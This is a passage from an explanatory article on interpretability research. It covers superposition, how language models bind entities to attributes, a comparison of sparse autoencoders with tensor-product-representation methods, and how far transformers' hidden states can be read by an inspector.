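In a VSA, "superposition" means adding several items together in one vector. Dhayalkar uses the word in this sense to describe a transformer's hidden state, because each layer adds its output to what is already there. Researchers who study neural networks' internals more often use it to mean that a network has more concepts than dimensions and so gives them directions that overlap slightly.

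A network can have either kind of superposition without the other. The Othello model's hidden state has 512 numbers and describes 64 squares at once, so it is a superposition in the VSA sense. But the 192 combinations of square and state could all have orthogonal directions in 512 dimensions, so representing the board doesn't require the other kind. Conversely, a network might represent 100,000 concepts in 4,096 dimensions but activate only one at a time. Both kinds can lead to crosstalk, which occurs when concepts with overlapping directions are active together.

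### How models tie entities to attributes

Language models also seem to bind things in ways that differ from a VSA's multiplication. In "The cup is blue and the bowl is green", a model has to keep the cup with blue. According to *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026), Feng and Steinhardt found in 2024 that models attach a matching "binding ID" vector to each entity and its attribute. The hidden states are roughly cup + ID₁, blue + ID₁, bowl + ID₂ and green + ID₂. To answer a question about the cup, the model looks up the attribute with the same ID. Leon (2025) adds in *A Survey of Brain-Inspired Mechanisms for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* that these IDs transfer from one task to another.

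This tagging works by addition, so it depends on keeping the four hidden states separate. Their sum would be cup + blue + bowl + green + 2ID₁ + 2ID₂, which would be the same if the cup were green and the bowl were blue. A probe that looks for role-filler products in a single hidden state could miss this kind of binding.

*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) describes a test of whether a model uses such IDs. When the question is about the first entity, the researchers subtract the average vector for the first ID and add the average for the second. If the model uses these IDs, it should then give the second entity's attribute. The researchers estimate the averages from half of the entities and test them on the other half, so the result can't depend on memorising particular words.

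Models may keep several records of the same binding. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) gave a model a list in which Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and asked what Tim loves. They then replaced the last token's hidden state with one from a prompt that asked about Ann, who came second in that prompt's list and loved pie. The model would now answer "jam" if it looked up the second position, "ale" if it looked up Ann, or "pie" if it followed a direct pointer to the answer.

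The researchers found all three mechanisms in nine models with between 2 and 72 billion parameters. In a list of 20 pairs, position controlled the answer at the beginning and end but accounted for only about 20 percent of the behaviour in the middle. A model that combined the three mechanisms agreed with the language models' next-token probabilities 95 percent of the time. Reading or editing one of these records isn't enough for an inspector, because another may determine the answer.

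Probes can read information in a transformer's hidden states that has no effect on certain answers. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) gave Qwen3-32B descriptions of eight characters, each with a trait such as patience or bravery. Probes could read both the current character's trait and the previous character's trait from the same hidden state. The two sets of probes used almost unrelated directions, so the model encoded the same trait differently depending on whether it belonged to the current or the previous character. The model used the previous character's encoding to work out who came after whom and whether neighbouring characters had conflicting traits. But to say whether anyone in the story was tall, or to name the tall character, it used only the encoding made while reading about that character.

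This may explain why many models could not say what Bob prepares after reading "Alice prepares, and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares, and Alice consumes drinks." In the first sentence, "food" is the object of both verbs, and these models seem unable to use two complete bindings at one token. Newer models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, answered correctly. Bogdan and Lindsey suggest that the newer models may have better binding mechanisms, in which case findings from smaller open models may not apply to the best current ones.

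Most of these experiments use facts that stay the same, but reasoning also requires tracking changes. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) notes that mechanistic studies had not examined this beyond toy models. A model can find the apple in Box 1 by matching IDs, but matching alone is not enough once someone moves the apple to Box 2.

### Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing

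Sparse autoencoders were the main existing alternative for reading a transformer's concepts without choosing them in advance. Zhang and McCoy compared them with autoencoders built from their TPR formulas, with one feature for each pair, such as "actor as subject". The table gives R² for rebuilding the hidden states and a feature score, which is the percentage chance that a feature is more active when its concept is present than when it is absent.

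| Model | R², trained | R², constructed | Feature score, trained | Feature score, constructed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | 0.98 | 0.93 | 72.5 | 99.8 |
| EmbeddingGemma | 0.99 | 0.97 | 92.6 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3-Embedding | 0.98 | 0.92 | 80.8 | 99.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.97 | 0.99 | 94.1 | 94.9 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.98 | 0.98 | 94.0 | 99.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 0.99 | 0.98 | 97.9 | 99.9 |

The constructed features match the concepts better, but Zhang and McCoy supplied those concepts, while the trained autoencoders had to find their own. When they specified which concepts a trained autoencoder should learn, it scored between 97 and 100. The constructed autoencoders' high R² also needs careful interpretation, because an autoencoder takes the actual hidden state as input and can give each feature any strength, whereas the TPR formula only has pairs that are present or absent. This probably explains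 why the constructed autoencoders can rebuild language models' hidden states much better than the formula they were built from.

Zhang and McCoy note that researchers still dispute how useful sparse autoencoders are. The features an autoencoder finds can be meaningful and can be used to steer a model. For example, amplifying a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature made one model mention the bridge repeatedly. But an autoencoder may list "actor as subject" and "actor as object" as separate features, with nothing to show that they are related. A TPR gives such a list an internal structure, but only for concepts that someone has already thought of.

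Circuit tracing studies how a model gets from one set of features to the next, which DISCOVER leaves open. Researchers draw a graph of the features that influenced one another on the way to an answer, then test it by suppressing some of those features, as in Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). Inspecting a model's reasoning would require both methods, because the graph describes how the model processes a particular prompt, while a DISCOVER formula covers thousands of prompts but leaves out the processing. McCoy and colleagues suggest that research on circuits could help explain how transformers build TPR structure and how later layers use it.

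### Transformers under the four conditions

Transformers are readable in this way only after a lot of preparation, whereas a VSA's designer has the roles and codebook from the start. DISCOVER goes from a known sentence to a vector, but an inspector needs to go from the vector to the sentence. Zhang and McCoy's constructed probes do this for subjects, verbs and objects, but only in sentences that follow a fixed template. McCoy and colleagues handled more varied inputs but chose the roles for each task by hand, including 3,771 for the programming task. Analysing GPT-OSS alone took more than 3,000 GPU hours. An earlier version of the method learned its own roles in small recurrent networks, and this approach might eventually reduce the manual work.

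The labels are reliable because the fillers are words and symbols in the prompt, but this also makes them less useful, since an inspector can already read the prompt. To solve 7 + −6 × 3, a person would first work out −18. The fit includes only the digits, signs and operators, so it would not show whether GPT-OSS also reached −18. An inspector of reasoning most needs to see intermediate results like this one, but their labels would be harder to check because the prompt doesn't contain the correct values.

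GPT-OSS passes the completeness test proposed for the parcel robot, which replaces the original vector with a fresh encoding of the reading. The model kept almost all its accuracy on six tasks after the replacement. But accuracy counts only correct answers, so it doesn't show whether the model makes the same mistakes with the new vectors. GPT-OSS gets 24 percent of the syllogisms wrong, and those are the cases an inspector would want to investigate. An R² just above 0.60 would also leave nearly 40 percent of the variation in a hidden state unexplained, which may not affect a simple task but could matter in an ordinary conversation. The formula can also fit well while including distinctions that the model doesn't make, because roles that count from both ends can reproduce roles that count only from the left.

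The evidence that transformers use this structure is the strongest, because editing a single bound pair changed GPT-OSS's answer as intended about nine times in ten. The hybrid's Python function in the previous section is more predictable, since it receives only the decoded symbols. Researchers have to show separately for each kind of content and question that a transformer uses the structure. For example, Qwen3-32B's record of the previous character affects its answer about who came next but not about who is tall.
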